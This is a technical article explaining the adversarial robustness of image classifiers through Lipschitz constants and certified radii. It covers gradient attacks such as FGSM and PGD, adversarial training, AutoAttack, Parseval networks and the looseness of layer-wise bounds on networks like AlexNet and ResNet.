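# Smoothness and adversarial robustness: the Lipschitz argument and Parseval networks

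## Classifiers, small perturbations and what smoothness means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example by labelling a photograph "cat" or "truck". Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving the correct answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. Deep neural networks trained in the ordinary way mostly lack it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that for every image they tried, on every network they studied, they could find a barely visible change that produced a wrong label. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered version "ostrich".

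An obvious explanation is that such a network is too steep, since its output changes a lot when its input changes slightly. Steepness is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant, and many researchers have tried to make networks robust by keeping this constant small. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt, a training method that tries to keep each layer from amplifying changes in its input. To judge both the explanation and the remedy, we need to know which part of a classifier can be smooth, and in what sense.

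### Scores, labels and margins

The network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It passes the list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which are set by training, adds a constant to each result and then applies a simple function to each number. The most common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer outputs a score for each of the K classes. The score function F maps an input x to these scores, F₁(x), …, F_K(x), and the predicted label is the class k with the highest score F_k(x).

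The score function is continuous, so a small enough change in the input moves the scores as little as one likes, but the label can still change abruptly. Suppose an image gets 4.1 for "cat", 3.9 for "dog" and less for everything else, and a slight change to the image brings the two scores to 3.99 and 4.01. Each score has moved by 0.11, and the label has changed from "cat" to "dog". Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a classifier that ever changes its answer cannot be Lipschitz in the strict sense, because every Lipschitz function is continuous. When researchers call a classifier smooth, they mean that its score function is smooth.

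The gap between the scores matters more than their level. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. In the example, if the image does show a cat, the margin falls from 0.2 to −0.02. A positive margin means the label is correct, but the size of the margin means little on its own because the units are arbitrary. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves every label unchanged but makes both the margin and the steepness of the scores 100 times larger.

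### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that the classifier gives a wrong label. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives three conditions: the altered input lies within a stated distance of the original, both have the same true class, and the classifier labels the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. The condition on the true class excludes changes that really turn a 3 into an 8. It is also why the spacing of the classes, later called r-separation, affects how much robustness we can require of a classifier.

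Robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to deliberately chosen perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. When the perturbations were chosen deliberately, a standard deviation of about 0.06 was enough to reduce accuracy to zero.

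To say how large a perturbation is, one needs a norm, a rule that gives a list of numbers a length. Two norms dominate the field. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁, …, δₙ,

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)  and  ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|.

The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single number in the image. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation, measured in the norm the experimenter has chosen. An ℓ∞ budget allows the attacker to change every number in the image by up to ε, whereas an ℓ2 budget allows large changes to a few numbers or slight changes to many.

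Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 numbers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the entries on the public leaderboard RobustBench, which uses a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for these images. The ℓ∞ budget is written in units of 1/255 because that is the smallest step in brightness that an image file with 8 bits per number can record.

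Neither budget's set of allowed changes contains the other's, so a robustness figure can't be interpreted without its norm and its ε. A change of 8/255 in every one of the 3,072 numbers, which the ℓ∞ budget allows, has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. That is about three and a half times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, this ℓ2 budget allows a change of only 0.009 per number, a little over two brightness steps. Applied to a single number, it allows a change of half the range from darkest to brightest, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

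### Attacks, adversarial training and proof

An attacker who knows the weights can find adversarial examples with the same calculus that trains the network. Training uses the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the scores favour wrong classes. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so training changes the weights in the opposite direction, while an attack holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The version that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient once, then moves every number in the input by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient there. On MNIST with ε = 0.25 in ℓ∞, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the test images after this single step.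 Iterated gradient attacks, chiefly projected gradient descent (PGD), take many smaller steps and pull the input back inside the budget after each one.

Adversarial training puts such attacks to use by training the network on adversarial examples made against its current weights. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min–max problem:

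minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label of x. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM examples and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets a network can overfit to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces and remain defenceless against PGD, so they trained with PGD.

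The measured robustness of their CIFAR-10 network depended heavily on the attack used. The network classified 87.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

For years, defences that did well against the attacks their inventors had tried failed against better ones. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) responded with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are improved forms of PGD, one looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and one uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. They tested 49 published models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but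 one. The accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models, including an MNIST defence that fell from 64.25% to zero.

Gradient attacks sometimes failed for almost trivial reasons. In one CIFAR-10 model, the scores were so large that the gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero at nearly every pixel, which gave attacks on that loss no direction for changing those pixels. The model kept 79.67% accuracy under one of the improved PGD attacks using that loss, but only 40.22% under the full suite of attacks. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, was enough to make plain PGD work again.

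*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench. According to Bunzel, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on that leaderboard at a perturbation size of 8/255 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack; the best model trained without regard to attacks classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly.

All these figures measure empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a stated set of attacks. This can only overestimate the true figure, since a better attack may exist. Certified robust accuracy can only underestimate it, because it counts a test input only if the model labels it correctly and a proof shows that no perturbation of size up to ε changes the label. The true figure lies between the two, and the gap is often wide. Brau and colleagues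 stress that being robust is different from being provably robust, since a network may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it, while the exact distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary is easy to compute but may be tiny.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L such that

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

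If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a function of one variable, this means that no straight line joining two points of its graph is steeper than L. For f(x) = x² with x between 0 and 3, the slope between points a and b is (a² − b²)/(a − b) = a + b. This can get arbitrarily close to 6 but never exceeds it, so the smallest possible L is 6. If x can be any real number, the slope has no upper limit, so f has no Lipschitz constant.

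The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity with the inputs restricted to a small neighbourhood of one point. Within 0.1 of the point 0.5, the function x² has a local constant of 1.2, a fifth of its constant on the interval from 0 to 3. The local constant matters because an attacker with budget ε can reach only the inputs within ε of the original. A network may be very steep in regions that contain no images but change slowly around every actual image, in which case its large global constant would overstate its vulnerability. Petersen and Zech make a similar point about deep networks, whose global bounds may be far more pessimistic than their behaviour near a given input.

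A Lipschitz constant also depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, with every weight equal to 0.01. In ℓ2, its Lipschitz constant is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, about 0.55, so a perturbation of size 0.5 can change the score by at most 0.28. In ℓ∞, the same function has a constant of 30.72, the sum of the absolute weights, and a perturbation of size 8/255 can change the score by up to 0.96.

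Brau and colleagues found that the margin of a standard 56-layer network fell from 10.2 to 0 within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07 from one CIFAR-10 image, an average slope of nearly 150. A change of that size, spread evenly, shifts each number in the image by roughly a third of one brightness step. They compared this network with a 1-Lipschitz network, whose scores never change by more than the input does. Its margin fell slowly, and they could certify its label out to a distance of about 0.24 from the margin and the Lipschitz constant.

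### Singular values and the spectral norm

Since layers consist largely of matrix multiplications, the steepness of a network depends on how much its matrices can stretch a vector. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. It stretches vectors in other directions by factors between 1 and 3. For instance, (1, 0) goes to (2, 1), about 2.24 times as long. A circle of radius 1 becomes an ellipse with half-axes of 3 and 1. These two numbers are the singular values of W, and the larger, 3, is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector's Euclidean length.

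The spectral norm of a matrix is exactly its Lipschitz constant in ℓ2, because the change in the output, Wx − Wx′, equals W(x − x′), the matrix applied to the change in the input. The norm depends on how the weights combine, so it can't be found by looking at them one at a time. No entry of W exceeds 2 and each row has length 2.24, yet the matrix stretches some vectors threefold, because its rows point in similar directions and their effects add up.

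### Three meanings of "smooth"

In the argument about robustness, "smooth" means that the score function has a bounded and preferably small slope, in other words a small Lipschitz constant. Petersen and Zech use the word this way, giving a moderate Lipschitz constant as an example of what makes a function smooth. Mathematicians more often use it to mean differentiability, the absence of corners. In everyday speech a smooth curve is one that bends gently, so it has low curvature, but neither low curvature nor differentiability implies a small slope.

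A function can have a bounded slope without being differentiable everywhere. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because the difference between |a| and |b| is at most |a − b| for any a and b, but it has no derivative at its corner, x = 0. ReLU also has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a corner at 0, where its slope changes from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues note that ReLU and similar operations keep their networks from being continuously differentiable, but gradient methods still worked in their experiments. Conversely, a differentiable function can have an unbounded slope, as x² does over the whole number line.

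Curvature has caused more confusion, because two early explanations of adversarial examples seem to contradict each other. They are compatible, since a linear function can be arbitrarily steep. Szegedy and colleagues described trained networks as "fairly discontinuous" and reported that the usual smoothness assumption fails. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear. A linear score has no curvature, but if it has n weights of average size m, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift it by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs. They demonstrated this with logistic regression, a purely linear model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25.

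## Why a small slope guarantees a stable prediction

### A linear score

A given perturbation changes a linear score by the same amount for every image. Suppose the score is the lead of "cat" over "dog" and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε. To lower the lead the most, the attacker subtracts ε wherever the weight is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative, so that every change lowers the lead. In the earlier example, with 3,072 weights of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift was 0.96, so any cat image with a smaller lead is misclassified as a dog. Goodfellow and colleagues base their linear explanation of adversarial examples on this mechanism.

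Random noise does so little because most of the terms in the same sum cancel when the signs of the changes are random. With 3,072 weights of equal size, the typical shift is about 0.017, about 55 times smaller than the deliberate one. Training on random noise therefore does little to prepare a network for attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, FGSM still fooled it on 86.2% of the test images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

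Deep networks are not linear. A ReLU network, for example, is made of linear pieces that meet at corners. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, and that the network was markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. This is evidence against the idea that networks behave linearly around each image, and it counts against linearity as the explanation of adversarial examples. It does not affect the guarantee derived below, which requires only that the slope is bounded.

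### From slope to certified radius

A linear score has the same slope everywhere. For a general score, whose slope can vary, we use the largest slope instead. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) restates the standard lemma that the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a differentiable score equals the greatest length of its gradient over all inputs, provided the set of inputs is convex, as the set of all possible images is.

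Now take a score function F with Lipschitz constant L in ℓ2, and an image x that it labels correctly with margin m. The attacker adds δ, and the list of scores changes by Δ = F(x + δ) − F(x). The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. By the definition of L, ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.
2. The lead of the correct class c over a rival j changes by Δ_c − Δ_j. This is at most √2 ‖Δ‖₂ in size, because (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) for any two numbers.
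3. The lead was at least m to begin with, so it is still at least m − √2 L‖δ‖₂.

The label can't change while that last quantity is positive, which gives

certified radius = m / (√2 L).

The √2 comes from the second step. L‖δ‖₂ bounds the Euclidean length of the whole list of score changes, so one score can move by that much only if the others stay fixed. An attacker narrows the gap between the correct score and a rival the most by lowering the first and raising the second by L‖δ‖₂/√2 each, which changes the gap by √2L‖δ‖₂. If the constant is measured in ℓ∞ instead, both scores can move by the full amount at once and the factor is 2. Brau and colleagues give a single formula that covers both cases and every ℓp norm in between.

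Suppose the correct class scores 3.0 and the best rival 1.2, a margin of 1.8. With L = 1, the certified radius is 1.8/1.414, or about 1.27. At that distance, the worst possible perturbation brings both scores to 2.1. With L = 100, the radius shrinks to about 0.013. The usual ℓ2 limit on perturbations for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so the guarantee covers all of them when L = 1 but only very small ones when L = 100.

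The proof gives a sufficient condition for stability at a given margin. If L is a valid limit on the slope and the margin at x is m, no perturbation shorter than m/(√2 L) changes the label. The proof does not guarantee a large margin. A network that outputs the same scores for every image has L = 0 and is perfectly stable, but it is useless. Rescaling the scores doesn't increase the guaranteed distance, because the margin and L change by the same factor. The proof also applies to whichever class scores highest, even if it is wrong, so a network that confidently mislabels an image has a certificate that the wrong label is stable, as Brau and colleagues point out. A large L does not imply that an adversarial example exists nearby, and whether robustness requires smoothness is a separate question.

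### Local slopes and global slopes

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave the first guarantee of this kind for individual inputs in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. Their guarantee refines the formula above. For each rival j, they divided the lead by the steepest slope of the difference F_c − F_j within some distance R of the image. The guarantee is the smallest of these quotients, or R if R is smaller, since the slopes farther away are unknown. One can then choose the R that gives the largest guarantee.

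Working with differences between scores helps because scores often move together. If brightening an image raises "cat" and "dog" equally steeply, each score has a large slope, but the lead of one over the other doesn't change. For linear scores, the lead and its slope fully determine the robustness, because the guarantee they give equals the distance to the nearest input at which the label changes.

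Hein and Andriushchenko objected to using a global constant because it may reflect only steep regions far from any actual image. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. They worked out their bound for networks with one hidden layer, but noted that the computation grows rapidly with more layers.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, returned to a global constant because using it takes little computation on large networks, and proved the formula with √2. They also measured how conservative the formula is. On a small convolutional network trained in the ordinary way, the median certified radius was 0.012, while their attack needed a median distance of 0.97, about eighty times as large, to fool the network.

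Tsuzuku and colleagues broke the gap into three factors. Using the global constant instead of the local one contributed a factor of only about 1.13, and a further factor of 1.82 separated the local guarantee from the distance the attack needed. By far the largest factor, about 40, came from computing an upper limit on the global constant by combining the constants of the separate layers. These figures are rough because the team could estimate the true constants only from the steepest gradients they found. Still, for this one network, the objection to global constants mattered much less than the difficulty of calculating them.

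The gap also depends on how the network was trained. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained the same architecture with a loss that requires a large margin relative to L, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. For a typical image, the guaranteed distance was then slightly larger than the distance at which the attack had fooled the ordinary network.

The formula also applies to the two networks that Brau and colleagues compared on one CIFAR-10 image. The standard network, a ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 that fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or roughly 100. The 1-Lipschitz network's certified radius of about 0.24 corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. Although this margin is thirty times smaller than the ResNet's, it guarantees the label over more than three times the distance within which the ResNet's label changed.

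If anything, the comparison understates the gap between the two networks. The ResNet's label changes at a distance of 0.07 and may change at a smaller one, whereas the other network's label provably cannot change within 0.24. But this is only one image, and 0.24 is less than half the usual budget of 0.5.

### The bound on the loss

Cisse and colleagues stated the argument for Parseval networks in terms of the average loss instead of the margin. Let Λ be the Lipschitz constant of the network's score function and λ that of the loss, regarded as a function of the scores. For any perturbation δ of size at most ε,

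loss(F(x + δ), y) ≤ loss(F(x), y) + λ ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖

and ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ Λε.

Since this holds for every allowed δ, it holds for the worst one. Averaging over all images gives

adversarial loss ≤ clean loss + λΛε.

"Parseval Networks" uses the log-loss, the standard loss for training classifiers. It converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Its Lipschitz constant λ in the ℓ2 norm is at most √2. The loss is steepest when the network puts nearly all the probability on one wrong class. It then rises by about one for each unit added to the wrong score and by about one for each unit taken from the correct score, so its gradient has a length of about √(1² + 1²) = √2.

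If the clean loss is 0.10, Λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the adversarial loss is at most 0.10 + 1.414 × 0.1, or about 0.24. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, because the correct class got a probability of at most one half. The attacker can therefore fool the network on at most 0.24 / 0.69, or about 35%, of images. With ε = 0.5, the bound on the loss rises to 0.81 and the same division gives more than 100%, so it no longer limits how many images the attacker can fool. With Λ = 100, the bound on the loss is already above 14 at ε = 0.1.

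This version of the bound is weak because it adds the same λΛε to every image's loss, however large the image's margin. Goodfellow and colleagues had identified the problem in logistic regression, where the loss for an image with margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and the worst attack lowers m by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If m = 5 and the attack lowers it by 0.96, the loss rises only from 0.007 to 0.017, because the loss curve is almost flat at large margins, but the bound allows it to rise to 0.97.

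Adding a penalty on the absolute weights to the training loss resembles the bound, because the penalty still applies when the margins are large. Adversarial training instead puts the shift inside the loss, where its effect fades as the margins grow. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, but a first-layer weight penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 was too strong and left the network with more than 5% error on its training images.

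### The second reason: generalisation

Cisse and colleagues gave another reason to keep Λ small, which concerns unaltered images. A network generalises if its average loss on new images is close to its average loss on its training images. Xu and Mannor's *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) provided the bound they used on the difference between these two losses.

That bound comes from dividing the space of labelled images into cells. If the loss varies little within each cell, a new image will have nearly the same loss as any training image in its cell. The training set may still over-represent some cells and under-represent others, and the resulting error grows with the number of cells and shrinks with the number of training images.

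A Lipschitz constant limits how much the loss can vary within a cell. If no two images in a cell are more than γ apart and they share a label, their losses differ by at most λΛγ. The number of cells depends on the covering number N, the smallest number of balls of radius γ/2 that together cover all possible inputs. With Y classes, n training images and a largest possible loss of M, the bound is

loss on new images ≤ training loss + λΛγ + M √((2YN ln 2 + 2 ln(1/p)) / n),

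and it holds with probability at least 1 − p. Small cells make the middle term small, but they raise N.

For inputs with as many dimensions as images, no choice of γ is a workable compromise. In ℓ∞, a ball of radius γ/2 is a cube with side γ. One cube with side 1 covers every possible CIFAR-10 image. With any shorter side, covering the space takes at least two cubes along each of the 3,072 dimensions, so N is at least 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits. With 50,000 training images, the last term is then more than 10⁴⁶⁰ times M, although no loss can exceed M.

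The other choice is γ = 1. The last term then drops to about 0.02M for p = 0.05, but the middle term becomes 2Λ, because λ is at most 2 in ℓ∞. Making 2Λ as small as 0.2 requires Λ = 0.1. No score could then differ by more than 0.1 between any two images, even a blank one and a photograph, so the network could hardly tell the classes apart.

Cisse and colleagues noted that covering numbers grow exponentially with dimension and concluded that controlling the Lipschitz constant Λ is critical. A smaller Λ lowers the bound, but if the bound still exceeds the largest possible loss, the decrease is not evidence that the network generalises better.

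Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022) made the most substantial repair in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*. The total number of cells can be, in their words, "prohibitively large", so they proved a version of the bound that largely replaces it with the number of cells that contain training images. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, they found far fewer occupied cells than cells in total, because real images occupy a small part of the space.

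Their bound depends on the total number of cells only through its logarithm, but for cubes in 3,072 dimensions even the logarithm is over 2,000. With ten classes, at least ten cells are occupied, so for 50,000 images their formula gives an error term more than twice the largest possible loss. They also tried coarser divisions, for instance by randomly projecting the images onto three dimensions, which left fewer than 30 of 100 cells occupied. This makes the error term small, but two images in the same cell can then be very far apart, so a small Lipschitz constant no longer ensures that their losses are similar.

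Xu and Mannor also proved that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". Weak robustness compares the average loss on sets of test images with the average loss on the training set. It places no condition on how the loss changes between neighbouring images, so the result does not prove that smoothness is essential. The stronger, cell-by-cell property implies generalisation, but *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a model that generalises well need not come from a robust learning algorithm.

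## How sensitivity multiplies from layer to layer

The formula for the certified radius needs a value for L, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The usual way to get one is to find a constant for each layer and multiply them.

### The composition rule

Suppose one layer f has constant L_f and the next layer g has constant L_g. For any two inputs x and x′,

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − x′‖.

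The first inequality follows from applying the definition of L_g to f(x) and f(x′), and the second from applying the definition of L_f to x and x′. The two layers together therefore have a constant of at most L_g L_f. Repeating this step for a network with K layers gives L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

Cisse and colleagues point out that this bound can grow exponentially with depth. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 3,300. Parseval networks aim for a constant of 1 in every layer, which would keep the bound at 1 however deep the network is.

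### What each kind of layer contributes

**Matrix multiplication.** The Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is the matrix's spectral norm. In ℓ∞ it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which follows from the earlier result for a linear score because each row computes one. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has a constant of √2 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ∞. The biases a layer adds cancel when we subtract one output from another, so they don't affect the Lipschitz constant.

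**Activation functions.** ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Other activations have to be checked individually, and Luo and colleagues correct some published values. For example, the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, has a constant of 1/4, where others had reported 1. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, has a constant of about 1.13, so twelve GELU layers alone multiply the bound by more than 4.

**Max-pooling** keeps only the largest number in each small window of a layer's output. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 in ℓ∞, and also in ℓ2 if the windows don't overlap. If 3 × 3 windows are placed two steps apart, one number can be the largest in four windows at once. A change to it then appears four times in the output, which doubles the change's Euclidean length, so the ℓ2 constant is 2.

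A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. This amounts to multiplying by a very large matrix, but the Fourier transform gives the matrix's norm without writing the matrix out. The transform splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, and the convolution rescales each wave (exactly, if the filter wraps around at the edges). By Parseval's formula, the transform preserves Euclidean length up to a fixed factor, so the norm of the convolution is the largest rescaling factor. For example, the filter (−1, 2, −1) turns a constant signal into zero, but it turns 1, −1, 1, −1, … into 4, −4, 4, −4, …. It stretches no signal more than this, so its norm is 4, although no weight is larger than 2.

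A real layer combines C input channels into D output channels, so each frequency has a D × C matrix instead of a single factor. The norm of the layer is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. Szegedy and colleagues gave this formula in 2013, along with a version for filters that skip positions. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) showed how to compute the norm without the Fourier transform. The standard method for computing the spectral norm of a matrix W multiplies a vector by WᵀW repeatedly until it points in the direction that W stretches most. They noticed that WᵀWx is the gradient of ½‖Wx‖², so the software that trains a network can do this multiplication for a convolution without building W.

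A block in a residual network adds its input to the output of a few layers φ, giving x + φ(x). The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so the block's Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of its branches' constants. If φ is 1-Lipschitz, the block has a constant of at most 1 + 1 = 2, and twelve such blocks in a row can reach 2¹² = 4,096, even though neither branch amplifies changes to its input. Luo and colleagues derive the same kind of bound by multiplying the constants along each route from input to output and adding the products. Twelve blocks have 4,096 routes, each contributing 1.

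The network reaches this bound if φ(x) = x in every block, because each block then doubles its input. If φ(x) = −x, a block outputs zero for every input. Parseval networks avoid the growth by taking a weighted average of the branches.

### The AlexNet calculation

Szegedy and colleagues applied the product rule to AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, which are plain matrix multiplications. They calculated these upper bounds for the layers:

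| Layer | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 |

The product is about 790,000. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a margin of 10 guarantees that the label stays the same only within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.000009. Changing one pixel value by a single brightness step moves the image over 400 times that far.

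The product leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which divide a signal by a measure of its strength. For a layer of the form x/(ε + ‖x‖²)^γ, where ε is a small constant and not the perturbation budget, the paper gives a bound of ε^(−γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, each such layer would add a factor of 10. The calculation also assigns max-pooling a factor of 1, but AlexNet's three pooling layers have overlapping windows, so a valid bound could be up to eight times larger.

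Szegedy and colleagues concluded that instability can appear as early as the first convolutional layer. They suggested penalising each layer's bound in the training loss, which they thought might help the network generalise, but they didn't try it. They cautioned that large bounds don't show that adversarial examples exist, even though small bounds guarantee that there are none. That guarantee holds only if the bounds are small relative to the margins.

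### Why the product overstates the slope

Suppose matrix A multiplies the first coordinate of a vector by 10 and the second by 0.1, while matrix B multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product rule gives a bound of 100. But applying A and then B returns every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and it is still 1 with a ReLU between them. The bound is loose because B shrinks most the direction that A stretches most. If the second matrix were another copy of A, both would stretch the same direction most, and the bound of 100 would be exact.

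In a trained network, the directions usually align only partly. Scaman and Virmaux showed that the product is exact only if each activation layer turns the most stretched output direction of one matrix into the direction that the next matrix stretches most. ReLU has little ability to do this because it can only set some of a direction's coordinates to zero. They analysed an idealised case in which the directions are random and each matrix stretches one direction far more than any other. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular because the positive and negative terms in their inner product cancel. ReLU can at best remove the negative terms, leaving positive terms that add up to about 1/π. Each activation layer therefore lowers the true constant by a factor of about π relative to the product. With five matrices and four activation layers between them, the product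 overstates the constant by a factor of about π⁴, or nearly 100. The overstatement is smaller in real networks because their layers are correlated and stretch several directions strongly.

Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) point to a second cause in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*: ReLU and max-pooling tend to shrink the distance between two signals. To test the effect of ReLU, they removed it from two ImageNet networks and compared the outputs for random pairs of photographs. The largest slope between two images rose from 0.0073 to 0.091 in AlexNet, and from 0.048 to 1,100 in GoogLeNet, a deeper network.

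### How large the gap is

The table compares the product with a tighter upper bound, where there is one, and with the steepest slope found by searching. Its one fully connected MNIST network comes from *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* by Bose (2022), a small student project. All figures use the ℓ2 norm.

| Network and data | Product | Tighter bound | Steepest slope found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
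| 4-layer convolutional, MNIST | 174 | 86 | 25.5 | Scaman and Virmaux |
| 10-layer convolutional, MNIST | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 108 | Scaman and Virmaux |
| 4-layer fully connected, synthetic 2D data | 33 | 21 | 6.6 | Scaman and Virmaux |
| 10-layer fully connected, synthetic 2D data | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | Scaman and Virmaux |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2,042 | 801 | 18.9 | Bose |
| AlexNet, convolutional layers only, ImageNet | 2,510 | none | 1.44 | Zou and colleagues |

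A search can only give a lower limit, because it may miss a steeper point. The true constant lies between the last two numbers in each row, which for the 10-layer MNIST network means between 108 and 820,000. The synthetic inputs have only two coordinates, so Scaman and Virmaux could cover the whole space with a fine grid and come very close to the true constant. Going from 4 to 10 layers multiplied the product by almost 600 but raised the slope on the grid only from 6.6 to 17.1, so in this case nearly all of the product's growth with depth came from the method of calculation.

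The largest slope found also depends on the search method. On AlexNet, Zou and colleagues found a slope of 1.44 by computing the steepest direction at each of 500 images. Comparing a million random pairs of images gave at most 0.0073, about 200 times less, because two photographs are far apart and the line between them rarely follows a steep direction for long. Bose's slopes also come from pairs of images, so they are probably far below the true constant. On two small CIFAR-10 networks with nearly equal products, 733 and 727, Bose's largest slopes were 2.25 and 19.28.

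The gap is much larger for deeper networks. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) studied ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope at any image they tried. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training began.

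Khromov and Singh argue that the slopes at real images are close to the constant that matters in practice. They trained a small network on three overlapping classes of points in a plane. The product was 389, while the steepest slope was 136 at the training points and 144 at a million points spread over the whole region. On ImageNet, with a smaller residual network, they blended the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes with one another to look for steeper ones. The slopes less than doubled and stayed far below the product. The product is therefore probably far too high, but the steepest slope found can't replace an upper bound in a certificate, because an attacker can use points that the search missed.

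### Exact computation and tighter bounds

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers of weights, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP. Each ReLU unit is either on or off at a given input, and each pattern of on and off units gives one of the network's linear pieces. Finding the constant means finding the pattern whose piece has the steepest slope. Trying every pattern takes a number of steps exponential in the number of units, as Pintore and Després (2024) note in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, and 100 units have about 10³⁰ patterns.

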